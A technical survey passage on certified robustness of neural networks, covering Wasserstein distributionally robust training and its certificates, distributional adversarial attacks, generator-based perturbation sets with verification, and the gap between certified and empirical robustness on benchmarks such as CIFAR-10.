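Write $\ell(\theta;z)$ for the loss of a network with weights θ on a labelled data point $z$, and $c(z,z_0)$ for the cost of moving $z_0$ to $z$. Let $P_0$ be the data distribution and $W_c$ the Wasserstein distance based on the cost $c$. Training for the worst case within a radius ρ means solving

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]$$

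The inner problem ranges over infinitely many distributions. A duality theorem replaces it with a search around each data point and a single number γ, which acts as a price per unit of movement:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)\big]\Big\}$$

$$\text{where}\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

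The function $\phi_\gamma$ is the robust surrogate, the worst loss near a data point after subtracting γ times the cost of getting there.

The upper bound in the theorem has a short proof. The definition of the surrogate gives $\ell(\theta;z)\le\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$ for any two points $z$ and $z_0$. For any distribution $P$ in the ball, averaging both sides over the optimal transport plan from $P_0$ to $P$ gives the average loss under $P$ on the left and the average surrogate under $P_0$ plus at most γρ on the right. Every γ therefore gives a valid upper bound, just as every choice of multipliers did in the verification problem. The other half of the theorem, which Blanchet and Murthy had already proved in a more general form, is that minimizing over γ makes the bound exact.

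The theorem also works for the error rate, as Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) show in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. A correctly classified point at distance $d$ from the decision boundary can stay where it is, with a loss of 0, or pay $\gamma d$ to reach the boundary, where the loss is 1. Its surrogate is therefore $\max(0,1-\gamma d)$. Take the four test points from the previous section, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, with an average budget of 0.1. Setting γ = 2 gives

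$$2\times 0.1+\tfrac14(0.8+0.6+0+0)=0.55$$

This equals the worst-case error of 55% found by moving the points one at a time. Setting γ to 1 or 5 gives valid but looser bounds of 65% and 62.5%, respectively.

The best γ for a given radius changes with the weights. Sinha and colleagues avoid finding it by fixing γ in advance and minimising the average surrogate, $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$. Training, rather than the user, then determines the radius, which is the average transport cost of moving each data point to its worst point. They call this the achieved level of robustness. A higher γ penalises movement more heavily, so the radius is smaller.

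Suppose the loss is $z^2/2$, the cost is $(z-z_0)^2/2$, γ is 3 and the only data point is $z_0=1$. The surrogate is the maximum of

$$\frac{z^2}{2}-\frac{3(z-1)^2}{2}$$

The derivative of the penalized loss, $z-3(z-1)$, is zero at $z=1.5$. At that point the loss is 1.125 and the penalty is 3 × 0.125 = 0.375, so the surrogate is 0.75. The achieved radius is 0.125, the transport cost of moving from 1 to 1.5. The certified loss at that radius is 0.75 + 3 × 0.125 = 1.125, which equals the loss at the worst point, $z=1.5$.

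With γ still at 3, the bound also holds at other radii but is looser there. At a radius of 0.5 it gives 0.75 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.25, while the true worst case is 2, which the bound would match with γ = 2. Under the penalty, points where the loss rises steeply move further, whereas ordinary adversarial training gives every point the same limit. A point at 2 would move to 3, at a cost of 0.5, four times the cost for the point at 1.

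### Why smoothness makes the search easy

If γ is 1 in this example, the squares cancel and the function to maximise is $z-0.5$. It has no maximum, so the surrogate is infinite. The penalty has to curve downwards faster than the loss curves upwards.

The smoothness constant $L$ makes this condition precise. It is the largest possible ratio of the change in the loss's gradient to the distance the input moves, and in the example it is 1. With the cost $\tfrac12\|z-z_0\|^2$ and γ above $L$, the penalised loss $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least $\gamma-L$. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly. In the example with γ = 3, a step size of 0.25 halves the distance to the peak at every step, so 15 steps starting from 1 end within 0.00002 of the peak at 1.5.

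A ReLU has no finite smoothness constant because its slope jumps at zero. Suppose the loss is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, with the same cost, γ = 3 and $z_0=-0.1$. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so gradient ascent stays there and gives a surrogate of 0, even though moving to $z\approx0.23$ would give about 0.07. The same failure occurs from any starting point less than $1/(2\gamma)$ below zero, so raising γ shrinks this region but never removes it.

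In large ReLU networks, many such kinks interact. Sinha and colleagues use the 3-SAT argument of Katz and colleagues to prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for these networks. Their proof uses a fixed limit on each input value, whereas the surrogate uses a penalty, so the proof supports their claim about the surrogate only indirectly. They recommend smooth activation functions such as the ELU, which equals the ReLU above zero and follows an exponential curve below it.

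### The algorithm and its convergence

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a data point $z_0$ from the training set.
2. Starting from $z_0$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ to find an approximate worst point $\hat z$.
3. Update the weights by a gradient step that lowers $\ell(\theta;\hat z)$.

Principled adversarial training is almost the same as training with PGD, except that a penalty replaces the projection onto a fixed ball. Sinha and colleagues used 15 ascent steps. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

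The weight update in step 3 ignores how $\hat z$ itself depends on the weights. This is correct at the exact peak, where a small movement of $\hat z$ has no first-order effect on the penalised loss. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average surrogate. With a suitable constant step size, $T$ training steps satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L}\,\epsilon$$

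Here Δ is the most that $F$ can fall from its starting value, σ measures the noise from sampling data points, and $L_\phi$ is the smoothness constant of $F$ in the weights. The constant $L_{\theta z}$ limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the input, and ε is the error allowed in the inner search.

The first term halves whenever the number of steps quadruples, which is the standard rate for training a non-convex model. The second term stays fixed as the number of steps grows, so the inner search only needs to be reasonably accurate. Both terms grow as γ approaches $L$. The theorem shows that training settles where the gradient is small, but not that the resulting network has a low loss.

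### The certificate

The final bound has to cover shifts of the true data distribution, although training uses only a sample of $n$ points. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all weights θ, radii ρ and penalties γ at once,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_i)+\epsilon_n(t)$$

The first two terms come from duality. The third, $\epsilon_n(t)$, accounts for the difference between the sample and the true distribution, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

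At the achieved radius, the first two terms add up to the average loss on the perturbed training points, as they did in the example. Computing them takes one more inner search per training point. Sinha and colleagues usually put an infinite penalty on changing a label, so the guarantee covers only shifts in which every moved image keeps its label.

### Experiments

The first test used two classes of points in the plane, one inside a circle and one outside it, with a gap between them. About 70% of the points belonged to the inner class, so a robust boundary should lie further out, away from the larger group. Sinha and colleagues trained tiny networks with γ = 2. Ordinary training and the fast gradient sign method produced lopsided boundaries. Their method with ELUs produced a symmetrical boundary further out, but with ReLUs the boundary remained uneven.

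On MNIST, all the methods reached at least 99% clean accuracy. PGD attacks, in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm, caused fewer errors in the network trained with the new method than in networks trained with PGD or the fast gradient sign method. When Sinha and colleagues perturbed individual digits until the networks misclassified them, their own network's mistakes looked more reasonable to a person because the altered digits had begun to resemble the predicted ones.

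They also plotted the certificate against an estimate of the worst-case test loss. The estimate stayed below the certificate, and on the synthetic data the two were nearly equal at the achieved radius. The plot illustrates the theory but is a weak test of it, because the plotted certificate omits $\epsilon_n(t)$, the term needed to cover the true distribution, and the estimate comes from gradient ascent, which can miss the worst case when the penalty is small.

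For this value of γ, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training digits. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ to train against larger perturbations, concavity failed for more than 10% of the digits, and the differences between methods became less clear. Compared with training against maximum-norm attacks, their method did as well or better against imperceptible perturbations but worse against large ones. They acknowledge that at small γ their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

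The last experiment applied adversarial training to Q-learning, in which a program learns a score for each action in each state from the rewards that follow. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. During robust training, the program replaced each new state with a nearby one that had a lower reward, subject to the penalty on distance. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics without retraining the program.

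| Environment | Average steps, ordinary training | Average steps, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

In three easier environments, both programs lasted the full 400 steps. The gains in the harder environments are large, but they were measured on three chosen changes, and no certificate covers any others. The method was compared only with ordinary training, so simpler methods, such as varying the physics at random during training, might have done as well.

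### How much the certificate proves

The robustness certificate depends first on smoothness. A poor choice of $\gamma$ only loosens the bound, but if gradient ascent stops short of the inner maximum, the computed surrogate is too low and the resulting bound may fall below the true worst-case loss. Predictor-verifier training avoids this problem because a simple calculation solves its inner maximisation exactly for any multipliers. When gradient ascent is used, smooth activations make it possible to add a margin for error. If the penalised loss is strongly concave with parameter $\gamma-L$, its maximum exceeds its value at any point by at most the squared norm of the gradient there divided by $2(\gamma-L)$.

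That calculation requires γ to exceed $L$ at every point the search could reach. Sinha and colleagues instead check the curvature at each training point, and describe this check as approximate. An image can pass even if there is upward curvature somewhere between it and its worst version. On MNIST, 2% of the training digits, or 1,200 images, failed the check. In a cautious certificate, each of these would count as having the largest possible loss, which would raise the average loss by up to 2% of that maximum.

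A proven value of $L$ avoids these gaps, but for deep networks it is usually far too large, like the Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks. Suppose the loss can't exceed 1 and the best provable value of $L$ is 100. Since γ must be at least 100 for a reliable search, the term γρ alone reaches 1 at a radius of 0.01, so the bound is useless at any larger radius.

Weber and colleagues saw this effect when they compared the certificate of Sinha and colleagues with their own Hellinger certificate. They used overlapping Gaussian clouds, moved every point by the same amount, and trained small ELU networks whose smoothness constants they could bound. Sinha and colleagues' certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. It also loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

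That test suits the Hellinger distance, because overlapping clouds still overlap after a small move. The Hellinger certificate might prove nothing for the red-tinted camera in the previous section. Still, the comparison shows that the Wasserstein certificate scales badly with network size, even with smooth activations and very simple data.

Another limitation is that the guarantee concerns the loss, while most users want to know the accuracy. An input that the network misclassifies has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the error rate is at most the certified loss divided by 0.69. A certified loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 14.4%, but at a certified loss of 0.7 the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. A few very confident mistakes can raise the average loss to 0.7 even when the error rate is low.

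The dual formula for the error rate avoids this conversion, but it needs each point's distance to the decision boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright derive the resulting training problem for linear classifiers, where this distance is easy to compute. For a deep network, a pointwise verifier can instead supply a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the distance. Using smaller distances only raises the surrogate, so the bound remains valid. If a verifier could certify only half of each distance in the four-point example, the guaranteed worst-case error would be 75% instead of 55%.

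The sampling term $\epsilon_n(t)$ also makes the bound loose, because the bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. The term depends on covering numbers, which count how many functions are needed to approximate every network in the class to a given accuracy. With $d$ weights, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$. For 100,000 weights and MNIST's 60,000 training images, this factor is about 1.3 before multiplying by constants, which is already far more than the typical loss of a good digit classifier. Sinha and colleagues concede that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

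This problem is easier to avoid than the others because duality applies directly to a test set. The first two terms then bound the loss under any shift of that sample, without $\epsilon_n(t)$. If we fix the network and γ before looking at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality extends the bound to the true distribution. With 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, this step adds about 1.5% of the largest possible loss to the bound. The certificate can therefore be useful for evaluating one finished network, provided the loss is bounded and the inner maximisation is reliable.

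### When it becomes ordinary adversarial training

Suppose the transport cost is zero for moving an input up to a distance ε and infinite beyond it. The surrogate is then the highest loss within distance ε for any γ, and minimising its average is the objective of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. In terms of distributions, this cost corresponds to a $W_\infty$ ball. It lacks the curvature that makes the search easy, so the convergence proof no longer applies.

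Staib and Jegelka described ordinary adversarial training as this special case in 2017. They also proved that an attacker whose budget applies on average across images is strictly stronger than one with the same budget for each image. Bai, Jiang and colleagues turned this stronger threat into a practical attack in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023). They write that, until then, even researchers who trained networks for distributional robustness had tested them with pointwise attacks.

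The attack by Bai and colleagues limits the root-mean-square size of the perturbations across the test set. It gives larger perturbations to images with steeper gradients, and can use smaller ones on images that need little change to be misclassified. The choice of loss matters a great deal because cross-entropy can keep increasing as already misclassified images are perturbed further, which wastes the perturbation budget. Bai and colleagues therefore used a loss that does not increase with further changes to those images.

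They tested leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models, on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Average accuracy was 57.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pointwise attacks, and 45.5% under the distributional attack. When the distributional attack used cross-entropy, accuracy was 61.3%, higher than under AutoAttack, even though the distributional threat was stronger in principle.

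### Approximating the worst case with gradients

Bai and colleagues' attack comes from a first-order approximation instead of duality. For a small budget δ, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$V(\delta)\approx V(0)+\delta\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Here $V(0)$ is the ordinary average loss, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ measures the gradient by how fast the loss can rise per unit of distance. In the example with loss $z^2/2$ at $z_0=1$, a movement of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, but the true worst-case loss is 1.125. The estimate ignores curvature, so it can be too low and, as Chu points out, isn't an upper bound.

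Bai and colleagues also derive an approximate lower bound on accuracy under attack, which takes about a second to compute for 100 images, compared with several minutes for AutoAttack. It is a fast estimate of robustness for small budgets rather than a certificate in the sense used here, because the proofs hold only as the budget approaches zero. They call their bounds certified, but in their tests at 8/255, the lower bound for some networks was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack.

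The same approximation can guide training. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed γ may be far from the best choice for the user's intended budget. Their method sets the budget directly and fine-tunes networks already robust to pointwise attacks. It extends TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images.

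An average budget is awkward to enforce in training, because the right perturbation for one image depends on the gradients of all the others. The method estimates the typical gradient size from a random 10% of the training set, then gives each batch a share of the budget according to its own gradients. Before fine-tuning, it resets the last layer or adds a little noise to all the weights.

Bai and colleagues tested this on five RobustBench networks, with up to 20 passes over the CIFAR-10 training data. Robustness to distributional attacks improved, while pointwise robustness stayed about the same. The gains were smaller for networks that had already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images, although fine-tuning on the original dataset alone still sometimes helped. These results all measure accuracy under attack and do not guarantee robustness.

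In 2018, Volpi and colleagues used Wasserstein training to improve a network's performance on distributions it had not seen in training. Better accuracy on a few new datasets is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that those datasets lie inside the Wasserstein ball that training covered.

Chu's method from the previous section does give true upper bounds. In the example, the loss can rise by at most $t+t^2/2$ when the point moves a distance $t$, so the method obtains the exact worst-case loss of 1.125 at a distance of 0.5, with no γ to choose. For a deep network, finding the largest rise at each distance is again a hard maximisation. Chu therefore replaces the exact maximum with an "adversarial score", a looser bound built layer by layer, which also covers the normalisation and attention layers of modern networks. The classification experiment measured how a model's capacity to fit random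 noise changes under attack, so it does not show how much accuracy the method could certify for a large image classifier.

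## Shifts described by a learned generative model

A Wasserstein ball large enough to include snow would also include many changes that no weather could produce. A better perturbation set would contain only the snowy versions of each photograph, but no simple formula specifies which images snow, fog or a change in lighting could produce. One solution, which yields pointwise certificates, is to train a generative model on examples of the change and define the perturbation set as the images the model can produce.

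### Transformations with a formula

Some visible changes don't need a learned model. Rotating an image by an angle θ moves the point at $(u,v)$ to

$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta,\;\; u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta)$$

and scaling multiplies both coordinates by a constant. The rotations of up to 10 degrees therefore depend on a single number, although they can change many pixels by a large amount. DeepG (2019) bounds each pixel value in terms of such numbers and passes the bounds to a deterministic verifier. TSS (2021) applies the transformation at random and bounds the class probabilities, as randomised smoothing does with noise.

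Smoothing over angles works because the angles of successive rotations add together. If an attacker turns an image by 5 degrees and the defence then turns it by a randomly chosen 7 degrees, the image ends up turned by 12 degrees, apart from small errors in fitting it back onto the pixel grid. But Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that these methods cover only a few hand-designed transformations.

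### Learning the set from pairs of images

In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of images, each with an original $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$. The encoder receives both images and outputs a probability distribution over latent codes, which are lists of numbers that describe the change. The prior network outputs a distribution over the same codes from the original alone. The decoder $g$ takes a code and the original and produces an altered image. Training reduces both the decoder's error in reproducing $\tilde x$ and the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's.

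The learned perturbation set contains the images decoded from a ball of codes:

$$S(x)=\big\{\,g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\;x)\;:\;\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation from the prior network, so ε counts standard deviations.

Wong and Kolter want such a set to have two properties. The necessary subset property requires the set to contain a close match for each real altered image, so that the set is suitable for attacks and certificates. The sufficient likelihood property requires real altered images to be likely under random codes, so that the model is useful for generating extra training data.

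They prove that a low enough training loss gives both the necessary subset property and sufficient likelihood. The main step for the necessary subset property is an averaging argument. Suppose the decoder's average squared error is 0.01 over codes drawn from a standard normal distribution, and take a ball that contains half of the probability. If every code in the ball had an error above 0.02, the overall average would exceed 0.01, so at least one code in the ball has an error of 0.02 or less. The full theorem also enlarges the ball to allow for the difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. For sufficient likelihood, they bound the average error over the whole ball, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the radius.

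Neither theorem limits how bad the worst image in the set can be. Wong and Kolter describe an error function with a spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. As $a$ grows, the average error goes to zero while the maximum goes to infinity. The set may therefore contain nonsensical images even when the training loss is low. It may also leave out the original image, because training only requires the decoder to produce altered versions of it.

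### Certified results on corruptions and lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter learned a set from 12 standard corruptions at their highest severity, including blurs, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression. They then applied randomised smoothing to the latent code, using 10,000 random codes per certificate. The three radii in the table are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the distances at which the encoder placed corrupted images.

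| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% certified accuracy at radius 2.7 may be a copying error, since it equals the clean accuracy and is more than twice the figure at radius 3.9.

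The certificates at radii of 2.7 and 3.9 mostly cover the milder corruptions. Wong and Kolter found that each corruption occupies its own range of distances, and that even a radius of 5 contains defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but not snow, frost or fog. At a radius of 10.2, an adversarially trained network kept 55.6% accuracy under attacks on the latent code, compared with 17.8% for a network trained directly on the corrupted images.

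The lighting experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. On a test set of only 30 scenes, the smoothed model was 30.7% accurate under varied lighting and had a certified accuracy of 12.4% at a radius of 7.35, the median distance.

Another limitation of these smoothing certificates is that they are proved for codes applied to a known original image, so the certified accuracies don't directly cover a deployed system that sees only the altered image. Suppose the camera delivers a foggy photograph $x'=g(z',x)$. The system doesn't have the original $x$, so it votes over images $g(z,x')$, which add random changes to an already foggy image. The certificate covers a vote over $g(z'+z,x)$, which requires the original. The two votes would agree if learned changes added up as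 rotations do, but nothing in the training ensures this.

### Verifying the generator and classifier together

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, avoid this problem by joining the decoder $G$ to the classifier $f$ and verifying the combined network:

$$z\;\mapsto\; f\big(G(x,\;\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,z)\big),\qquad \|z\|\le\delta$$

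The original image is fixed, so the code $z$ is the only input. The verifier has to prove that the correct class scores highest for every code in the ball. A successful proof gives a deterministic guarantee about the classifier's prediction on the altered image itself.

The main obstacle is the decoder's last layer, which uses sigmoids to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. There is one for each output value, so 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A sigmoid, $\rho(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$, is an S-shaped curve. Unlike a ReLU, it never becomes exactly linear, however often branch and bound splits its input range. Earlier verifiers enclosed the curve once between straight lines and had no way to continue if the proof failed. Wu and colleagues use counterexample-guided refinement instead:

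1. Abstract: replace each sigmoid with the region between two straight lines, and keep the ReLUs exact.
2. Try to prove: run the Marabou verifier on this approximation. If it finds no violation, the property also holds for the real network, as with any relaxation.
3. Check the counterexample: compare each sigmoid's output in the violation with its true value. If they all match, the counterexample is real and the search ends.
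4. Refine: otherwise, add tighter bounds for sigmoids whose outputs don't match, and return to step 2.

Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between −4 and 4, and the counterexample has an input of 2 with an output of 0.70. The true output is 0.88, so the counterexample is false. The verifier can exclude it by adding a lower bound made of two straight pieces that meet just below the curve at 2:

$$\hat v\;\ge\;\begin{cases}0.88+0.21\,(v-2) & \text{if } v\le 2\\ 0.88+0.05\,(v-2) & \text{if } v>2\end{cases}$$

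Wu and colleagues prove that two pieces are always enough to exclude a false value. Each new bound can add a pair of cases for the verifier to check, so the program adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. Using fine bounds for every sigmoid from the start was much slower. The loop is sound, but it may need many rounds, and each proof attempt in the experiments had a 20-minute limit.

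### Tests on shear and fog

Wu and colleagues compared three solver settings on the first 100 correctly classified test images. They raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could no longer decide the property. The table gives the average certified radius and solving time, with ranges over six pairs of generator and classifier for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10.

| Solver setting | MNIST shear, radius | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 fog, radius | CIFAR-10 time |
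|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds only (DeepPoly/CROWN) | 0.080–0.104 | – | 0.120–0.219 | – |
| Branch and bound, fixed lines for sigmoids | 0.106–0.139 | 8–76 s | 0.154–0.273 | 8–34 s |
| Branch and bound with refinement | 0.118–0.157 | 84–192 s | 0.172–0.287 | 58–141 s |

Most of the improvement came from branch and bound, which increased the radius by 25–41%. Refinement added another 5–13% and took 2 to 18 times as long. It helped more on an ordinary pixel-perturbation benchmark with a nine-layer sigmoid network, where it raised the number of certified images from 57 to 96 out of 99.

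The certified radii are small. If the codes of real foggy images follow the standard normal distribution that the model assumes, only 23% lie within 0.287 of the centre when there is one latent dimension, and fewer do when there are more. At δ = 0.5, the verifier certified 11 of 100 images for fog and none for shear, but 86 for CIFAR-10 brightness.

Training on the expected shift raised certified robustness. Wu and colleagues certified 86.6% of correctly classified digits at δ = 0.1 for a classifier trained with generated shear, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training and 73.8% after adversarial training with PGD. All the classifiers were smaller than popular architectures such as ResNet.

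### Paths through the latent space

A verifier can handle larger changes if it considers only a line of codes. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then join the two codes with a straight line. The images decoded along this line show the head turning from one side to the other. The aim is to prove that a second network, which detects attributes such as baldness, gives the same answers along the whole line.

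Ordinary convex relaxations fail here because a convex set that contains both ends also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless double image. Mirman and colleagues' verifier, ApproxLine, follows the line itself. Each ReLU layer can bend it, so the verifier cuts it wherever a unit's input crosses zero and tracks the straight pieces. To limit their number, it replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes and uses interval arithmetic on those. (Wu and colleagues could start from linear bounds, probably because their small balls contain only similar images.)

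For one photograph, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of 40 attributes stayed the same throughout the turn. The method can also bound the share of a path on which an answer holds. When they gradually added a moustache to a face, the "no beard" answer was stable on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path, with no sampling error. The decoder had about 74,000 units, but the guarantee covers only a one-dimensional path, so it does not apply to a head that also tilts slightly.

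### When the generator misses real snow

Suppose a company trains a generator on photographs of light, dry snowfall and proves that its classifier recognises a stop sign in every image generated from a given ball of latent codes. Wet snow then sticks to half of a real stop sign. The proof still holds for the generated images, but the classifier may fail on a photograph of this sign if no code in the ball produces it.

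The learned set covers even familiar snow only approximately, because a real photograph will almost never match a generated image exactly. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 test, the average squared error between a corrupted image and its match in the learned set was 0.005 per pixel value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of 18 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, or a Euclidean distance of 3.9 for the whole image. To cover this difference, a verifier could in principle certify a ball around each generated image, but a Euclidean radius of 3.9 is beyond what current methods can certify for most images. The CIFAR-10 snow and fog also came from a computer program, so even a perfect match would not show that the set covers real weather.

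Wu and colleagues accept that the quality of the generator limits the guarantee, but they argue that a failed proof yields a counterexample that a person can inspect. The classifier is at fault if the image shows a clear stop sign in snow, while a meaningless smear means the generator is at fault and may need more training data. A successful proof still identifies a large class of images that the classifier handles correctly.

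Inspecting counterexamples can reveal images that the generator should not produce, but not images that it fails to produce, because those never appear as counterexamples. A bad generator can even make the proof easier. If the decoder ignored the latent code and returned the original photograph, a complete verifier could certify every correctly classified image at any radius.

An engineer could reveal that decoder's flaws by testing it on new pairs of clear and snowy photographs. For each pair, the engineer would search for the code that best reproduces the snowy photograph, then check the remaining error and whether the code lies within the certified radius. Wong and Kolter's approximation error measures the first. The check covers only the kinds of snow that someone has photographed, and Wu and colleagues note that collecting matched pictures of the same street can be expensive. They also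 want people to review the generated shifts, which would help if the reviewers looked for what was missing as well as what looked wrong.

### Generators in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models can produce more realistic images than the small decoders in these experiments, but their many denoising steps make them hard to verify. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) verifies a small diffusion model, but one that plans movements rather than describing image shifts. To make this feasible, it uses short trajectories, few denoising steps and a small latent space, with randomness only in the starting point. Verification still took considerably longer than for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce their output in a single run.

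Other recent work uses the older generators. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a variational autoencoder on a vehicle's camera images and divides its latent space into regions that correspond to different control actions. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to the latent codes of GANs and, separately, to named attributes that they switch on or off at random. They found that classifiers that base their predictions on such attributes were not consistently more robust. They tested only generated images, whose codes are known, so the results don't show how well the certificates carry over to photographs.

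Yang and colleagues certify vision-language models without using an image generator. These models map images and text to vectors in the same space and choose the label whose text vector is closest in direction to the image's. Two text prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane, and the method rotates the part of the image vector that lies in this plane. Each label's score is a simple function of the angle, so the method can calculate exactly where the predicted label changes. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the range and then becomes "samosa".

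This needs no pictures of triangular gyoza, so nobody has to collect pairs. But the proof covers only rotated vectors, and the vector of a real photograph of a triangular gyoza may not lie on the certified path.

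## The gap between certified and empirical robustness

Certified accuracy is usually much lower than accuracy under attack. This difference involves two gaps, both concerning pointwise guarantees, though people often treat them as one. First, some test images withstand every attack tried on a given network but have no certificate, because the attacks are too weak or the proofs too loose. Second, the best certifiable networks are less accurate than the best adversarially trained ones, both on unaltered images and under attack.

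In the 2018 CIFAR-10 results of Dvijotham and colleagues, the certifiable network had an error of 67.28% under attack and a verified upper bound of 73.33%. This left 6.05% of the test images undecided, meaning that the attack failed on them but they were not certified. An adversarially trained network of the same size had nearly the same error under attack, 68.08%, but its bound was 100%, so 31.92% of the images were undecided. A much larger adversarially trained network had an error of 54.2% under attack and 12.7% on unaltered images, compared with 67.28% and 51.36% for the certifiable network.

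Let $E_A$ be the accuracy under attack of the best adversarially trained network, $E_C$ the accuracy under attack of the certifiable network, and $C$ its certified accuracy. The difference that people usually quote is then the sum of the two gaps:

$$E_A-C=(E_A-E_C)+(E_C-C)$$

For 2018 this gives a gap of 19.1 points, of which 13.1 come from the difference between the two networks and 6.0 from undecided images. A better verifier for the certifiable network can reduce only the 6.0 points from undecided images.

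### The best results side by side

For CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, the top network on RobustBench in April 2026 was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack. The list is a little out of date, since its newest model dates from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% for a vision transformer that isn't on the list, based on their own evaluation. The table compares these two networks with the certified results that Melis and colleagues collected, all in percent.

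| Network | Training | Source | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/2) | Adversarial, 50 million generated images | Wu, Song and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 | – |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial, 300 million generated images | RobustBench | 93.68 | 73.71 | – |
| CNN7, the teacher for AD-CERT | Adversarial | Melis and colleagues | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
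| CNN7, AD-CERT | Certified | Melis and colleagues | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | Certified by its architecture | Melis and colleagues | 54.84 | – | 40.39 |

SortNet's 40.39% may no longer be the record, because Altstidl's group has since reported higher certified accuracies from training on generated images.

RobustBench's top network is 37.87 points ahead of AD-CERT's certified accuracy, and the table allows a rough breakdown of that lead. Images that the verifier left undecided account for only 0.85 points, so even a perfect verifier couldn't raise the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy above 36.69%. Another 5.30 points separate the AD-CERT network from its teacher, which has the same architecture. The remaining 31.72 points separate the teacher from the top network, which is far larger and was trained on far more data.

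Undecided images matter more at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's accuracy under attack is 4.02 points lower than its teacher's, and 3.31% of the images are undecided. On TinyImageNet, its accuracy under attack is 2.02 points lower, and 2.95% of the images are undecided.

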